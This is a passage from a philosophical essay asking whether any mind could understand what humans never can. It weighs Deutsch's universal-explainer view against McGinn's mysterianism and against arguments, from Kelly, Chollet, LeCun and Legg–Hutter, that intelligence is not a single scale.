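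Deutsch also offers an account of how natural selection could have produced an unlimited ability, which Urban finds hard to believe. He told Sana that creativity evolved so that people could pick up the culture around them. An ape can copy a movement but not a complicated act with a purpose, because it would have to work out what the act was for. Our ancestors became good at guessing such purposes. Deutsch thinks that *Homo erectus* and the Neanderthals had the same ability, and that for hundreds of thousands of years people almost never used it to ask whether there was a better way to make a campfire. His account explains how we could have a talent for physics that nobody needed at the time, but a talent can be useful far beyond its original purpose and still have limits.

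### People who cannot total a bank slip

If people are universal explainers, that should be true of everyone, not just physicists. Patel pointed out that 21 to 24 percent of Americans scored at the lowest level in a national survey of adult literacy. He said that people at this level cannot do things like find the expiry date on a driver's license or total a bank deposit slip, which raises the question of whether they could explain quantum computing.

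Deutsch said yes, in principle. People with such severe brain damage that they can't do what an ape can do have a hardware problem. But if nearly a quarter of the population can't total a bank slip, he said, the cause is "definitely software". He compared them with Brett Hall, an acquaintance who would like to speak Mandarin and has a brain capable of learning it, but will never want it enough to do the work. When some of Deutsch's relatives had to move to a country whose language they had never expected to speak, they learned it quickly.

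On Deutsch's view, a person needs both the desire to learn a new idea and the background knowledge to understand it. Someone who thinks in terms of pride, manliness and fear instead of logic would have to learn many of a civilization's ideas before learning about quantum computers.

Patel found it mysterious that people would choose both to do badly on tests and to take badly paid jobs. He added that the IQ scores of identical twins raised in different families correlate at about 0.8, which he said is roughly the correlation when the same people take the test on two different days. Deutsch answered that researchers cannot control for everything, and that parents might unknowingly respond to some trait in a child in a way that affects IQ. Patel objected that this trait would have to be obvious enough for adoptive parents to react to it reliably, yet hidden from every researcher who had looked.

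Patel seems to have the stronger argument in this exchange, but Deutsch doesn't need to win it. If genes give some people faster brains or more working memory, those are hardware differences that he says notebooks, computers and time can make up for. He could accept that IQ differences are largely inherited and still hold that no healthy person has a ceiling.

The literacy survey doesn't refute that either, because it records what adults can do now, not what they could do after twenty years of excellent teaching. But it is hard to say what would refute it. If somebody failed even after twenty years, Deutsch could say the person hadn't really wanted to learn or hadn't been ready. He may be right in many cases, but since he could say this about any failure, we can't use it to identify those cases.

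### Finite brains and mindless steps

One objection to calling the brain a universal computer is that brains are finite, while a true universal machine never runs out of tape. In Walker's *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, Deutsch answers that every real computer is finite. The computer he was speaking on had limited memory and would eventually break down, but neither limit affected the conversation, so for that purpose it behaved exactly like a universal machine. He also told Patel that no computer could have enough time or memory to simulate the whole universe. He thinks it is important to distinguish these limits from limits on what a machine can compute.

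This works well for a computer in the middle of a video call, but whether a brain's limits matter is what is in dispute. An idea might have so many parts, each depending on all the others, that a person would need to hold hundreds of them in mind at once to understand it. Paper can store all the parts, but a reader takes them in a few at a time. People often get around this by grouping parts and naming the group, as chess players do with familiar positions, but nobody has shown that every idea can be grouped in this way.

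Another objection is that carrying out a program by hand isn't the same as understanding it. The philosopher John Searle imagined a man who speaks no Chinese sitting in a room with a book of rules for manipulating Chinese characters. By following the rules, he writes sensible answers to questions in Chinese without knowing what the questions or answers mean. Similarly, a person who simulated an alien's brain by hand, one step at a time, might write down a brilliant theory and understand none of it.

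Some philosophers reply that the man, the book and the paper together understand Chinese, even though the man doesn't. That would not do much to show that we could understand the aliens. A single neuron in Einstein's head played some part in the theory of relativity without understanding it, and if our part in the aliens' thinking were like the neuron's, we would hardly say that we had understood the aliens.

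Deutsch can accept most of this. He says that adding 357 to 753 in his head is mindless. He also holds that nobody can transfer knowledge directly to another person, because the learner has to guess at the idea and rebuild it. So he doesn't think that following an alien program by hand would amount to understanding it. But then being able to follow the program doesn't help him show that we could understand it, and the argument from mental arithmetic supports only his claim about computers.

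Aaronson gives an example of how little it means to say that a computer could do something in principle. Two people judge each other to be conscious after exchanging a limited amount of information, which he generously puts at no more than 10<sup>20</sup> bits. A table could list every possible conversation up to that length, along with what a particular person would say next, and a computer could imitate that person by looking up the replies. The table would be finite, so the task is computable, but it would be far too big to fit in the observable universe. We could "in principle" use the same method to hold up one side of any alien conversation.

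### Thirty-two million years

Aaronson complains more broadly that philosophers ask whether a problem is computable but forget to ask how much computation it takes. Whether a computation takes 10 seconds or 20 may be a matter for engineers, but he argues that computer scientists also deal with gaps so vast that we have to treat them as differences in kind. Two of his examples are the gap between reading a 400-page book and reading every possible 400-page book, and the gap between writing down a thousand-digit number and counting up to it.

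Suppose, as a round figure, that an alien brain performs 10<sup>15</sup> (a million billion) steps a second. A person imitating that brain with pencil and paper, at one step a second, would need 10<sup>15</sup> seconds, or about 32 million years, for each second of the alien's thought. Three seconds of thought, perhaps enough for a short sentence, would take about 95 million years. The work would take even longer in practice, because the person would also have to look up the rule for every step.

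Deutsch would say that we should use a computer. At 10 billion steps a second, a computer would take about 28 hours to work through one second of the alien's thought, and a computer as fast as the alien would keep up with it. On Sana's podcast, he said that a very fast artificial mind would simply have a fast computer, and that "a human can have a fast computer" as well.

By Aaronson's standard, a difference of this size is still only a difference in speed. The vast gaps he has in mind grow with the size of the problem. Multiplying two *n*-digit numbers by the method children learn at school takes about *n*<sup>2</sup> steps, while trying every combination of *n* yes-or-no choices takes 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps, a number that doubles with each extra choice. The alien's advantage over the person with the pencil is always a factor of 10<sup>15</sup>, whatever the problem, and better technology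 can remove it.

An advantage of 10<sup>15</sup> helps far more on some problems than on others. In a year, at one step a second, a person could try every combination of about 25 yes-or-no choices. The alien could manage about 75. If the work grows only as the square of the problem's size, the alien could handle problems about 32 million times as large as the person could in the same time. Deutsch concedes to Patel that nobody could solve some versions of the traveling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a list of cities, within the age of the universe. The aliens would soon get stuck on it too unless they had a much better method, which would be knowledge they might be able to teach us.

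So the 32 million years do not show that the aliens' minds are of a higher kind. They are not strictly a ceiling either, because more time would overcome them. But Deutsch's reply requires that we can think with the fast computer, which takes more than owning one. A person who reads 250 words a minute, eight hours a day, for 60 years reads about 2.6 billion words. If the shortest explanation of some alien theory were a trillion words long, reading it once would take about 380 such lifetimes. A computer could process it quickly, but that would not make any person understand it. Nobody knows whether any theory needs an explanation that long, though the best explanations in physics so far have been remarkably short for how much they explain.

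Deutsch told Patel that we could use the technology of any faster computer to speed up our own thinking by the same amount. Patel doubted that the speed and memory of human brains could be expanded so easily, and nobody has yet done it on anything like the scale required. If it is possible, no alien would have a kind of thought forever closed to us. But a person who needed a large artificial extension to the brain to follow the aliens would be very different from the person with a pencil in Einstein's remark. Whether this would still count as human understanding depends on how much of the thinking the original brain did.

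### Deutsch on thinking machines

Deutsch applies the same view to artificial general intelligence, or AGI, by which he means a program that can think about anything a human can. He expects people to create one eventually and says it will be a person, with a person's rights. He told Sana that he sees no reason why having AGIs around would be better than having more humans around. He finds large language models very useful and thinks they have made him write perhaps twice as fast, but he says their development is going in almost the opposite direction from AGI.

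David Deutsch could be persuaded that a particular machine had general intelligence. At a meeting on 24 September 2025, described in SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI*, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, suggested that language models might solve quantum gravity within a few years. He asked about a future model, GPT-8, that solved it and could explain why it had chosen that problem and how it had found the answer. According to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, Deutsch agreed that this would be convincing evidence of general intelligence. He thinks human thinking is distinctive because people choose their own motivations, so the machine's reasons for picking the problem would matter as well as its answer.

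A machine that passed Altman's test would be consistent with Deutsch's view that no mind is of a higher kind than ours. It would have solved a problem that had defeated human physicists for about a century, but it would also have explained the solution to them, and Deutsch expects people to be able to follow any explanation. His view would be harder to defend if a machine produced a theory that made correct predictions, and that other machines could learn and improve, but that generations of physicists with the best teaching and tools never understood. He could still say that the physicists had not found the right way to learn it, but he would have to explain why the machines had.

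## The view that the human mind has its own ceiling

Colin McGinn thinks there is at least one true theory that humans will never learn, the theory of how a brain produces consciousness. The philosopher Owen Flanagan nicknamed people with views like this the "new mysterians", after the rock group Question Mark and the Mysterians. They think consciousness has a natural explanation, but that human minds are the wrong kind to find it.

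### McGinn's argument

McGinn, in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), says that a mind can be cognitively closed to a property as well as to a theory. A mind is closed to a property if it could never form a concept of it. Closure differs between species. A monkey can grasp things that a rat can't, and humans have a concept of electrons, which monkeys presumably lack. Electrons are real even though monkeys can't think about them, so a property might be ordinary and still closed to us.

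He assumes that some natural property of the brain, which he calls P, accounts for consciousness. Life came from lifeless matter without a miracle, and he thinks consciousness must have too. People could look for P by examining their own experience or by studying the brain, but he argues that neither method will find it.

Through introspection we can observe our experiences, but not how they depend on the brain. However closely you attend to a pain, you won't discover which feature of your brain makes it possible. McGinn also argues that we can form concepts only of the kinds of experience we have ourselves, so we have no concept of what a bat experiences when it navigates by echoes. A general theory of how brains produce experience would have to cover bats, and we couldn't understand it without that concept.

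This argument depends on how much the theory has to convey. A person born blind can learn how eyes and brains distinguish red from green. Similarly, a theory of bats might explain which brain states go with which experiences without conveying what the experiences are like. McGinn would say such a theory leaves out the part that needs explaining.

Studying the brain has a different problem. A surgeon can see a brain's shape, color and texture, but not what the patient is experiencing. Our senses show us things laid out in space, and McGinn thinks no spatial property could let us understand the brain's link to consciousness. He asks readers to imagine seeing something in a brain that would remove the mystery, and predicts they will fail.

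Scientists often infer things that no one can see, so McGinn must also argue that inference cannot lead us to P, the property of the brain that explains consciousness. He says that we form theoretical concepts by extending what we observe, as when we arrived at the concept of a molecule by imagining much smaller versions of ordinary objects. He argues that we will only ever need more physical concepts to explain physical facts about the brain, and that none of those concepts will explain consciousness. He concludes that we cannot grasp P, and that the link between brain and consciousness seems miraculous only because we lack the concept that would make it look ordinary.

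But neuroscientists collect reports of experience as well as physical facts. They ask volunteers to say when they see a face while a scanner records their brain activity, and then have to explain why certain experiences go with certain recordings. McGinn considers introspection and the study of the brain separately, but someone trying to explain how the two fit together might need a concept that neither would have suggested alone. McGinn could reply that nobody has any idea what such a concept would be like. That is true, but people once had no idea what the concept of an electron would be like either.

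McGinn also mentions that mathematical concepts don't seem to come from either perception or introspection, an exception that weakens his case. He imagines a very different mind that forms all its concepts the way we form mathematical ones, and that might find the problem of consciousness easy. But humans have mathematical concepts too, and physicists already use them to describe things quite unlike shrunken versions of ordinary objects.

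### Rats and nine-year-olds

Noam Chomsky distinguishes problems, which humans can in principle solve, from mysteries, which they can't. He illustrates the difference with a rat in a maze. Rats can learn to alternate left and right turns. In a prime-number maze, the correct turn is right at every prime-numbered junction (2, 3, 5, 7 and so on) and left at the others. A rat might memorize the route through a short maze, but it would never learn the rule, so it would fail in a longer one.

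A person who had never heard of prime numbers might well get lost too, but somebody could teach that person the rule. So a problem that people have failed to solve, even for a very long time, is not necessarily a mystery in Chomsky's sense.

Chomsky considers it a truism that some things are beyond human understanding. A mind with no built-in structure would learn nothing, he argues, and the structure that lets it learn some things must prevent it from learning others. Similarly, the genes that reliably give us arms also prevent us from growing wings. This is a good reason to expect limits, but it isn't quite a truism. Turing's universal machine also has a definite structure, but that structure doesn't limit which programs it can run.

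In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), Thomas Nagel imagines people with a permanent mental age of nine. They can talk and wonder about the world, but they will never understand general relativity. One of them, who is philosophically inclined, suspects there are facts that he and everyone like him can never conceive of. He is right, and we know some of those facts. Nagel thinks other beings could likewise conceive of facts that we can't.

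Nagel was arguing against the idea that whatever exists must be conceivable to humans. His story makes sense, which is all that argument requires. He stipulates that the nine-year-olds can't learn more, and the story doesn't show that we are like them. Deutsch would presumably say that anyone who can wonder about the limits of knowledge could learn relativity, given enough time and a patient enough teacher.

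### Questions we can ask

The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected that comparisons with animals miss an important difference. A monkey doesn't understand electrons, but it isn't baffled by them either, because it can't ask what an electron is. We can ask how brains produce consciousness, and we understand the question. Boudry and colleagues quote Dennett's later remark that framing a question you call unanswerable starts the inquiry that might answer it.

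McGinn's 1989 article already contains a reply. He describes a mind that can form ideas only by copying what it perceives, as David Hume thought human minds do. It could notice that the pressure in a sealed container of gas rises with the temperature and wonder why, but it could never form the concept of a molecule. Young children often ask questions whose answers they can't yet understand, and Nagel's nine-year-olds would be in that position permanently. So McGinn is right that understanding a question doesn't guarantee that you could understand the answer, but Dennett is also right that animals that can't ask the question are poor evidence that we can't answer it.

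In *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995), Dennett also argued from language. Chomsky and Fodor both emphasize that people can in principle understand any of the endlessly many sentences of their language. Of all the possible books written in short, grammatical English sentences, one gives the best explanation of consciousness, and Dennett saw no reason why we couldn't read and understand it. One reply is that understanding a sentence takes more than recognizing its grammar. A nine-year-old can read the short sentence "Mass curves spacetime" aloud without learning any physics.

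His argument about questions also poses a problem for optimists. If an animal can't even ask about most of what lies beyond it, the same may be true of us, and we couldn't tell from a list of questions we had failed to answer. Tyson worries about the questions we can't think to ask.

### What we cannot even imagine

Wolpert (2022) asks what we could ever learn about such things. In a version of the essay for the magazine Aeon, excerpted by the Santa Fe Institute, he describes his dog, which can sit on command and fetch a ball. He suspects the dog cannot imagine that its food comes in a can made from processed rocks, or that machines make the white lines that slowly lengthen across the sky.

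Wolpert thinks language may be the most important aid to thought that humans have developed, but he emphasizes its limits. Sentences and mathematical proofs are both finite strings of symbols. We may be lucky that so much of reality fits into such strings, or we may be unable to conceive of the parts that don't.

A nineteenth-century proof by the mathematician Georg Cantor shows that finite strings of letters can't describe every number. You can put all these strings on one endless list, with the shortest first and each length in alphabetical order, but no such list can contain all the decimals between 0 and 1. Given any list of decimals, you can write a new one, using only 4s and 5s, that differs from the first entry in its first digit, from the second entry in its second digit, and so on. The new decimal isn't on the list because it differs from every entry. There are therefore more decimals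 than descriptions, and in any one language most decimals have no description of their own.

But Cantor's proof is itself a finite string. Mathematicians can't name most real numbers individually, yet they can prove facts about all of them, including that most have no name. Language can have severe limits and still let us learn something about what lies beyond them. The same limit would apply to any aliens who wrote in finite strings, so it isn't specific to humans.

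Boudry and colleagues, writing two years before Wolpert, were more hopeful than he was about mathematics. They called it an "indefinitely extensible" language and counted it among the main reasons to doubt that human understanding has a fixed limit.

### Brains with tools, and with other brains

McGinn's critics accuse him of confusing an accurate theory with one that makes intuitive sense. Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, argue that people can have either without the other. Ptolemy's astronomy, in which the Sun goes around the Earth, made intuitive sense but was false, while quantum theory is accurate but counterintuitive. So even if the true theory of consciousness would always bewilder us, we might still discover it.

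This is a good reply to the steps in McGinn's argument that rely on how baffled readers feel, such as when he asks them to imagine something in a brain that would remove the mystery. It is weaker against his claim that physical data can lead us only to physical concepts, because that claim is about which theories we can form.

Vlerick and Boudry also disagree with McGinn about what would count as an answer. Suppose neuroscientists find a formula that predicts exactly what a person is experiencing from measurements of their brain. If the formula is part of a coherent and accurate theory, Vlerick and Boudry would say we have access to the truth about consciousness, whether or not the theory makes intuitive sense. McGinn wants to know how the brain produces the experience, which even a perfectly predictive formula might not explain.

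Intuition can also improve with practice. Boudry and colleagues point out that experts in quantum mechanics often sense that a result is wrong before they can explain why. People also build new analogies on old ones. Physicists once pictured the atom as a tiny solar system, and Newton had earlier explained orbits by imagining a cannonball fired from a mountaintop.

Boudry and colleagues argue more broadly that mysterians underestimate what people can do with the help of writing, mathematics, computers and one another. Climate scientists use equations and computers to model the climate, which nobody could do in their head. The physicists involved in discovering the Higgs boson, a particle, in 2012 understand the discovery between them, though probably no single physicist understands every detail. Boudry and colleagues suggest that other animals may be like an adding machine, which does one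 job, while humans with their tools are more like a universal computer.

McGinn could answer that adding more minds of the same type adds no new ways of forming concepts. A thousand of his Humean minds could fill notebooks with measurements of gases without ever thinking of a molecule. A powerful enough microscope might help them by giving them a picture of molecules to copy, though it is hard to see how they would build such a microscope. He would say that no microscope can help us understand consciousness, because it would only show us more things laid out in space.

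Mathematicians can prove that a set of tools can't do a job. In 1837 Pierre Wantzel proved that a compass and an unmarked straightedge can't divide every angle into three equal parts. Starting from a length of 1, you can use these tools to construct only lengths that you can calculate by adding, subtracting, multiplying, dividing and taking square roots. To divide a 60-degree angle into three, you need a length that solves the equation 8*x*<sup>3</sup> − 6*x* − 1 = 0, and no combination of those operations gives one. But if you put two marks on the straightedge, you can divide any angle into three by an ancient Greek method.

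Wantzel knew exactly what his tools could produce and what the job required. McGinn doesn't have a complete account of how humans form concepts, and he can describe P only as whatever explains consciousness. Boudry and colleagues object that, to be sure the problem is beyond us, he would have to know the nature of consciousness, how the human mind is built and why the two don't match. That asks slightly too much, since Wantzel could prove his result without dividing the angle. But it is fair to expect more evidence from McGinn, given how confident he is. Kuhn, in *McGinn’s Ultimate Mystery (Mysterianism)*, quotes him as writing in 2000 that human intelligence "will never unravel" the bond between mind and brain.

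Boudry and colleagues also want mysterians to show that no possible combination of aids, including those not yet invented, would bring us any closer to an answer. Nobody could meet that standard, even if McGinn were right. Vlerick and Boudry claim only that McGinn's argument fails to show that anything is beyond the human mind, and they concede that they haven't shown that nothing is.

### What evolution can tell us

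Many mysterians think evolution makes a human ceiling almost certain. The psychologist Steven Pinker argues that natural selection solves immediate problems using few resources. Our ancestors had to find food and get along with their neighbors. They didn't need to understand the universe to have children, so selection didn't favor brains that used extra resources to do so.

Our brains can already do much that our ancestors never needed, which counts against this argument. Boudry and colleagues imagine alien anthropologists visiting Earth 40,000 years ago. The aliens conclude that because humans evolved among slow, medium-sized objects in weak gravity, they will never understand curved spacetime or quantum wave functions unless their biology changes. Human biology has hardly changed since, yet physicists now have excellent theories of both.

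In the seventeenth century, John Locke predicted that we could never have a true science of matter because our ideas of it depend so heavily on our senses. McGinn admires Locke's reasoning but admits that Locke now seems to have been wrong about physics. Arias Domínguez (2019), in *La clausura cognitiva permanece abierta*, complains that McGinn's thesis fits badly with intellectual history, and adds that McGinn himself acknowledges that it is more an intuition than an argument.

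Selection can favor a brain that helps an animal understand fruit, weather and neighbors, even if it is useless for anything else. So evolution doesn't support the opposite conclusion either, which some people draw, that an organ that uses so much energy would never have evolved unless it made the world intelligible.

Humans still probably have a ceiling somewhere. Every other species we know of seems to have one, and it would be surprising if a brain that evolved to deal with such a small part of the world could grasp every truth. But we can't infer from evolution where the ceiling is. Our ancestors needed neither quantum theory nor a theory of consciousness, and we have found only the first. In *How Our Biology Constrains Our Science*, Vlerick (2017) notes that nobody has made clear exactly how our genes constrain science, and thinks this leads people to conclude too quickly that parts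 of the world are beyond our understanding.

### A ceiling with nobody above it

Even if McGinn is right about consciousness, Tyson's aliens might be no better off. McGinn writes that a large increase in general intelligence wouldn't help. However big our descendants' frontal lobes become, they will still be stumped if they form their concepts from perception and introspection. He thinks the answer may even be quite simple, because consciousness appeared early in animal history and seems biologically primitive compared with language. This gives him a reply to Deutsch's dilemma, since we would lack a particular way of forming concepts rather than speed, memory or anything supernatural.

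McGinn calls a problem relatively closed if some possible minds could solve it and others couldn't, and absolutely closed if no possible mind could. Arithmetic is relatively closed, because humans can do it and armadillos can't. He leaves open which applies to consciousness, but says he wouldn't be surprised if it were absolutely closed, in which case the limit would apply to every possible mind and not only to human ones.

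All computers share such a limit. Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop. The limit applies to both the fastest supercomputer and the cheapest phone, so it doesn't put either above the other. According to Scientific American's *Within Any Possible Universe, No Intellect Can Ever Know It All*, Wolpert had earlier worked out a mathematical limit on what any physical intellect can know about the past, present or future.

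In the 2022 essay he is more interested in getting past our limits. He suggests we might do so by meeting an alien intelligence or by building a hypercomputer, a machine more powerful than any Turing machine. A hypercomputer could determine whether any ordinary program eventually stops, though it couldn't do the same for every program written for hypercomputers. If such machines are possible, there could be a whole series of them, each able to solve problems that the one below it can't. Nobody knows whether the laws of physics allow any hypercomputer.

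Minds could also differ without one being higher than the other. In *Too hard for our kind of mind* (London Review of Books), Fodor summarized McGinn's view as the claim that we aren't smart enough to solve the problem of consciousness or, "what maybe comes to the same thing", that we are smart in the wrong way. The difference matters for Tyson's question. Chomsky has suggested that whatever makes a mind good at some tasks may make it bad at others, and McGinn thinks that our talent for physics may be what stops us from understanding consciousness. A species that found consciousness easy to explain might never discover molecules. That species and ours could each be permanently unable to follow the other's best work.

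## The view that intelligence is not a single scale

If one species can explain consciousness, another can discover molecules, and neither can follow the other's work, there may be no answer to which species is more intelligent. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of WIRED, thinks the same is true of minds in general. In *The AI Cargo Cult* (2017), an essay better known as "The Myth of a Superhuman AI", he argues that "smarter than humans" is meaningless.

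### Squirrels and ladders

Kelly asks readers to rank eight animals by intelligence, including an octopus, a parrot, a gorilla and a squirrel. He says there is no scientific evidence for such a ranking, because zoologists have many measures for many types of thinking. A squirrel, he writes, can remember for years where several thousand acorns are, which is far beyond human memory, but many of its other abilities are weak compared with ours.

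He also argues that because every living species has some three billion years of successful reproduction behind it, bacteria are as highly evolved as humans and there is no evolutionary ladder with us at the top. This is right about ancestry but shows little about intelligence, because species that have been evolving for equally long can still differ in a particular ability, as bacteria and cheetahs do in speed.

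The example of the eight animals is a better argument, though it might show only that zoologists lack a good measure of intelligence. Things can be ranked before there is an instrument to measure them, and people knew that boiling water was hotter than ice long before they had thermometers. But all sensible ways of comparing temperatures give the same order, whereas a memory test and a planning test may rank the same two animals in opposite orders.

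Kelly thinks trade-offs will also stop any one mind from doing everything better than we do. A Swiss Army knife does many jobs passably, and a specialized tool does each of them better. This is a good reason to expect a generalist to lose to specialists, but a mind could surpass humans at everything and still lose to the best chess program at chess and to squirrels at finding acorns. Trade-offs are also much less strict when resources can grow. A new laptop can be faster and lighter than one from 1995 and also store more.

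### Specialized for human tasks

The AI researcher François Chollet agrees with Kelly that human intelligence is specialized. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills across a range of tasks, allowing for what it knew at the start, how much practice it had and how hard it is to generalize to the new tasks. If two beginners reach the same level at chess, one after 50 games and the other after 5,000, the first is more intelligent by this definition. A program that needed millions of games might play better than both and still be less intelligent than either.

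On this definition, nobody can say how intelligent a mind is without specifying the tasks. *On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2021) quotes several of Chollet's examples of tasks that don't suit us. People are good at finding a short route through a set of points, but when they have to find the longest route, they do worse than a simple rule based on always choosing the farthest point. Still, Chollet sees no reason to assume that human efficiency is an upper bound, and thinks people may build systems that generalize better or cover a wider range of tasks.

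This kind of efficiency is difficult to measure. Chollet uses a series of puzzles called ARC-AGI, which he designed to be easy for humans and hard to solve by memorization. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that these puzzles may measure a talent for one class of puzzle instead of general intelligence.

Yann LeCun, another AI researcher, illustrates our specialization with a thought experiment. About a million nerve fibers run from each eye to the brain. Suppose a surgeon cuts one optic nerve and inserts a device that reconnects the fibers in a fixed but random order. The brain would still receive the same information, but LeCun is sure that even an infant's brain would never learn to see as well, because the brain is wired for neighboring fibers to carry neighboring parts of the scene.

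Nobody has tried this, but even if LeCun is right, the limit applies to the unaided brain. Neighboring points in a scene usually have similar brightness, so a computer with enough recordings could probably work out which fibers belong side by side and restore the order.

### LeCun and Hassabis

In December 2025, LeCun argued publicly about this with Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, LeCun said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence and that humans only seem general to themselves. He said humans are terrible at chess, for example, because they don't have enough memory to search through the possible moves.

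Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system must specialize to some degree, but said the brain is approximately a Turing machine, so in theory it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He was more impressed that humans had invented chess than worried that they play it imperfectly.

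Two months later, LeCun and three co-authors answered at greater length in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They argue that Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best human player ever, is good at chess only by human standards, since it isn't hard to write a program that beats him. They doubt that the brain is even approximately a universal computer. Even if it is, they say, its limited memory, time and attention let it handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

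Hassabis and LeCun may both be right, because Hassabis is talking about what a brain could learn in theory and LeCun about what it can learn in practice. But the "tiny sliver" is weaker evidence than it sounds. For just ten yes-or-no inputs, there are 2<sup>1,024</sup> possible rules (a number with 309 digits) for turning them into a single yes or no. Almost none of these rules has any pattern, and no finite mind, including those of Tyson's aliens, could store more than a minute fraction of them. Counting the rules doesn't show whether we are missing any worth knowing, which is the question that matters.

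Goldfeder and colleagues also rely on the No Free Lunch theorem, according to which all methods do equally well when you average their results over every possible problem. Suppose you see 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 and have to guess the next digit. If every continuation counts equally, half of them start with 0 and half with 1, so no method of guessing does better than a coin toss. Chollet accepts the theorem but notes that our universe is not an even mixture of all possible problems. The theorem also applies to humans and chimpanzees, yet humans can still be better at solving the problems this universe contains.

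### Strange intelligence

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. The number of possible goals and environments is huge, and they argue that any way of weighting them is arbitrary. One weighting might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, while another, equally plausible, gives a very different result.

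They call an intelligence familiar to the extent that it resembles ours, and strange when its strengths and weaknesses form a pattern we aren't used to. A strange intelligence might have brilliant insights in one field and also mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle. They argue that one such mistake is evidence of a blind spot, not of a lack of intelligence. Humans have blind spots too, and our optical illusions might look ridiculous to a creature that didn't experience them. An excellent score on one test also doesn't show that a strange intelligence is good at anything else.

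This creates a problem for Tyson's inference from alien toddlers. We assume that a species whose toddlers can do Hawking's calculations must be ahead of us in everything because a person who is very good at one kind of mental test will probably be good at others. That pattern might not hold in another species. Its adults could be hopeless at something any human child can do, and that wouldn't put them below us either.

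Chilson and Schwitzgebel claim only that one failure, or a few, proves little. Failures across a wide range of tasks would be much better evidence. Their point about weights also leaves open how often the choice of weights matters. Two reasonable models might rank a dolphin and a gorilla in different orders but both rank a human above a clam.

### Letting mathematics choose the weights

Legg and Hutter tried to avoid arbitrary weights by including every task that a computer could set and giving simpler tasks more weight. In *Universal Intelligence*, they define an agent's intelligence, written Υ, by this formula:

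Υ(π) = Σ<sub>μ∈E</sub> 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> V<sub>μ</sub><sup>π</sup>

- **π** is the agent: any rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- **μ** is an environment, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward. In one example, the environment tosses two coins, the agent guesses the number of heads, and a correct guess wins the coins.
- **V<sub>μ</sub><sup>π</sup>** is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1.
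- **K(μ)** is the environment's complexity: the length, in bits, of the shortest program that specifies it.
- **E** is the set of all environments that a program can specify and whose total reward never exceeds 1. The symbol **Σ** means that you add up the results for all of them.

Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so one with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024 and one with a 20-bit program has a weight of about a millionth. An agent therefore gains slightly more from a thousandth of the reward in the first environment than from all of the reward in the second.

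Legg and Hutter needed unequal weights because there are infinitely many environments. They gave simpler ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. They point out that intelligence tests rely on it too. A test-taker who continues 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10 is marked correct, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects Occam's razor as a basis for measuring intelligence.

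On Legg and Hutter's measure, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores very low because it can only play chess. A simple program that keeps a table of which actions have worked well scores higher. Legg and Hutter don't know how well a human would do, but they suggest that the brain may be so specialized for human senses that we wouldn't score much higher than some learning programs.

The highest possible score belongs to AIXI, an ideal agent that considers every environment it might be in and always takes the action with the best expected reward. AIXI's score is therefore a ceiling for every possible mind, though no computer could run AIXI exactly. Even AIXI wouldn't be best at everything. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) remarks that you wouldn't want it to drive your car, because a system that started with knowledge of Earth would drive better.

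Nobody can calculate the scores exactly, because no program can calculate K for every environment. To be sure you had found the shortest program for an environment, you would have to rule out all the shorter ones. Some of those would still be running, and there is no general method for determining whether they will ever finish. Legg and Hutter suggest estimating an agent's score by testing it on a random sample of environments.

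A more serious problem is that a program's length depends on the machine that runs it, which Legg and Hutter call the reference machine. You can always add a translator, so switching machines changes each K by no more than the translator's length. But a 20-bit translator can change a weight by a factor of a million. Legg and Hutter admitted that a different machine could change how agents rank, but they expected little difference between simple machines when the agents were highly intelligent.

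Hutter later helped prove how bad the problem can get. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) describe an environment in which pressing the left button first brings full reward forever and pressing the right button first brings none. A suitable reference machine can give this environment 99.9 percent of the weight. Every agent that presses left first then scores above 0.999, and every agent that presses right first scores below 0.001, whatever else they can do. On some reference machines, an agent that does nothing comes close to the top score. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective".

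It would be reasonable to exclude these contrived machines, but that requires a rule for deciding which machines are natural, and Leike and Hutter know of no successful one. Legg and Hutter replaced the choice of weights with a choice of machine, which looks more objective but can affect the result just as much.

### Better at everything

Some comparisons don't depend on the weights at all. Suppose three minds take the same three tests:

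| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mind A | 9 | 2 | 5 |
| Mind B | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| Mind C | 10 | 7 | 6 |

With equal weights, A and B tie at 16 points. A wins if test 1 counts for even slightly more than test 2, and B wins if it counts for less. Test 3 makes no difference because A and B have the same score on it. Which of the two is more intelligent therefore depends on what you value.

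Mind C beats both A and B under any weights, as long as no test counts negatively and at least one counts for something. The scores don't need equal units either. If a teacher regraded test 1 so that 5, 9 and 10 became 5, 90 and 91, the tie between A and B would disappear, but C would still be ahead. So "beyond us" can have a clear meaning without a single scale if it means at least as good as us at every task and better at some. This definition doesn't measure distance, so it gives no meaning to "1 percent beyond us".

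The definition needs a limited list of tasks, because Leike and Hutter prove that no agent can beat another in this way across all computable environments. Wherever two agents would act differently, you can construct an environment that rewards one choice forever and punishes the other. For example, a chimpanzee would beat Einstein in an environment that rewarded exactly what the chimpanzee would do.

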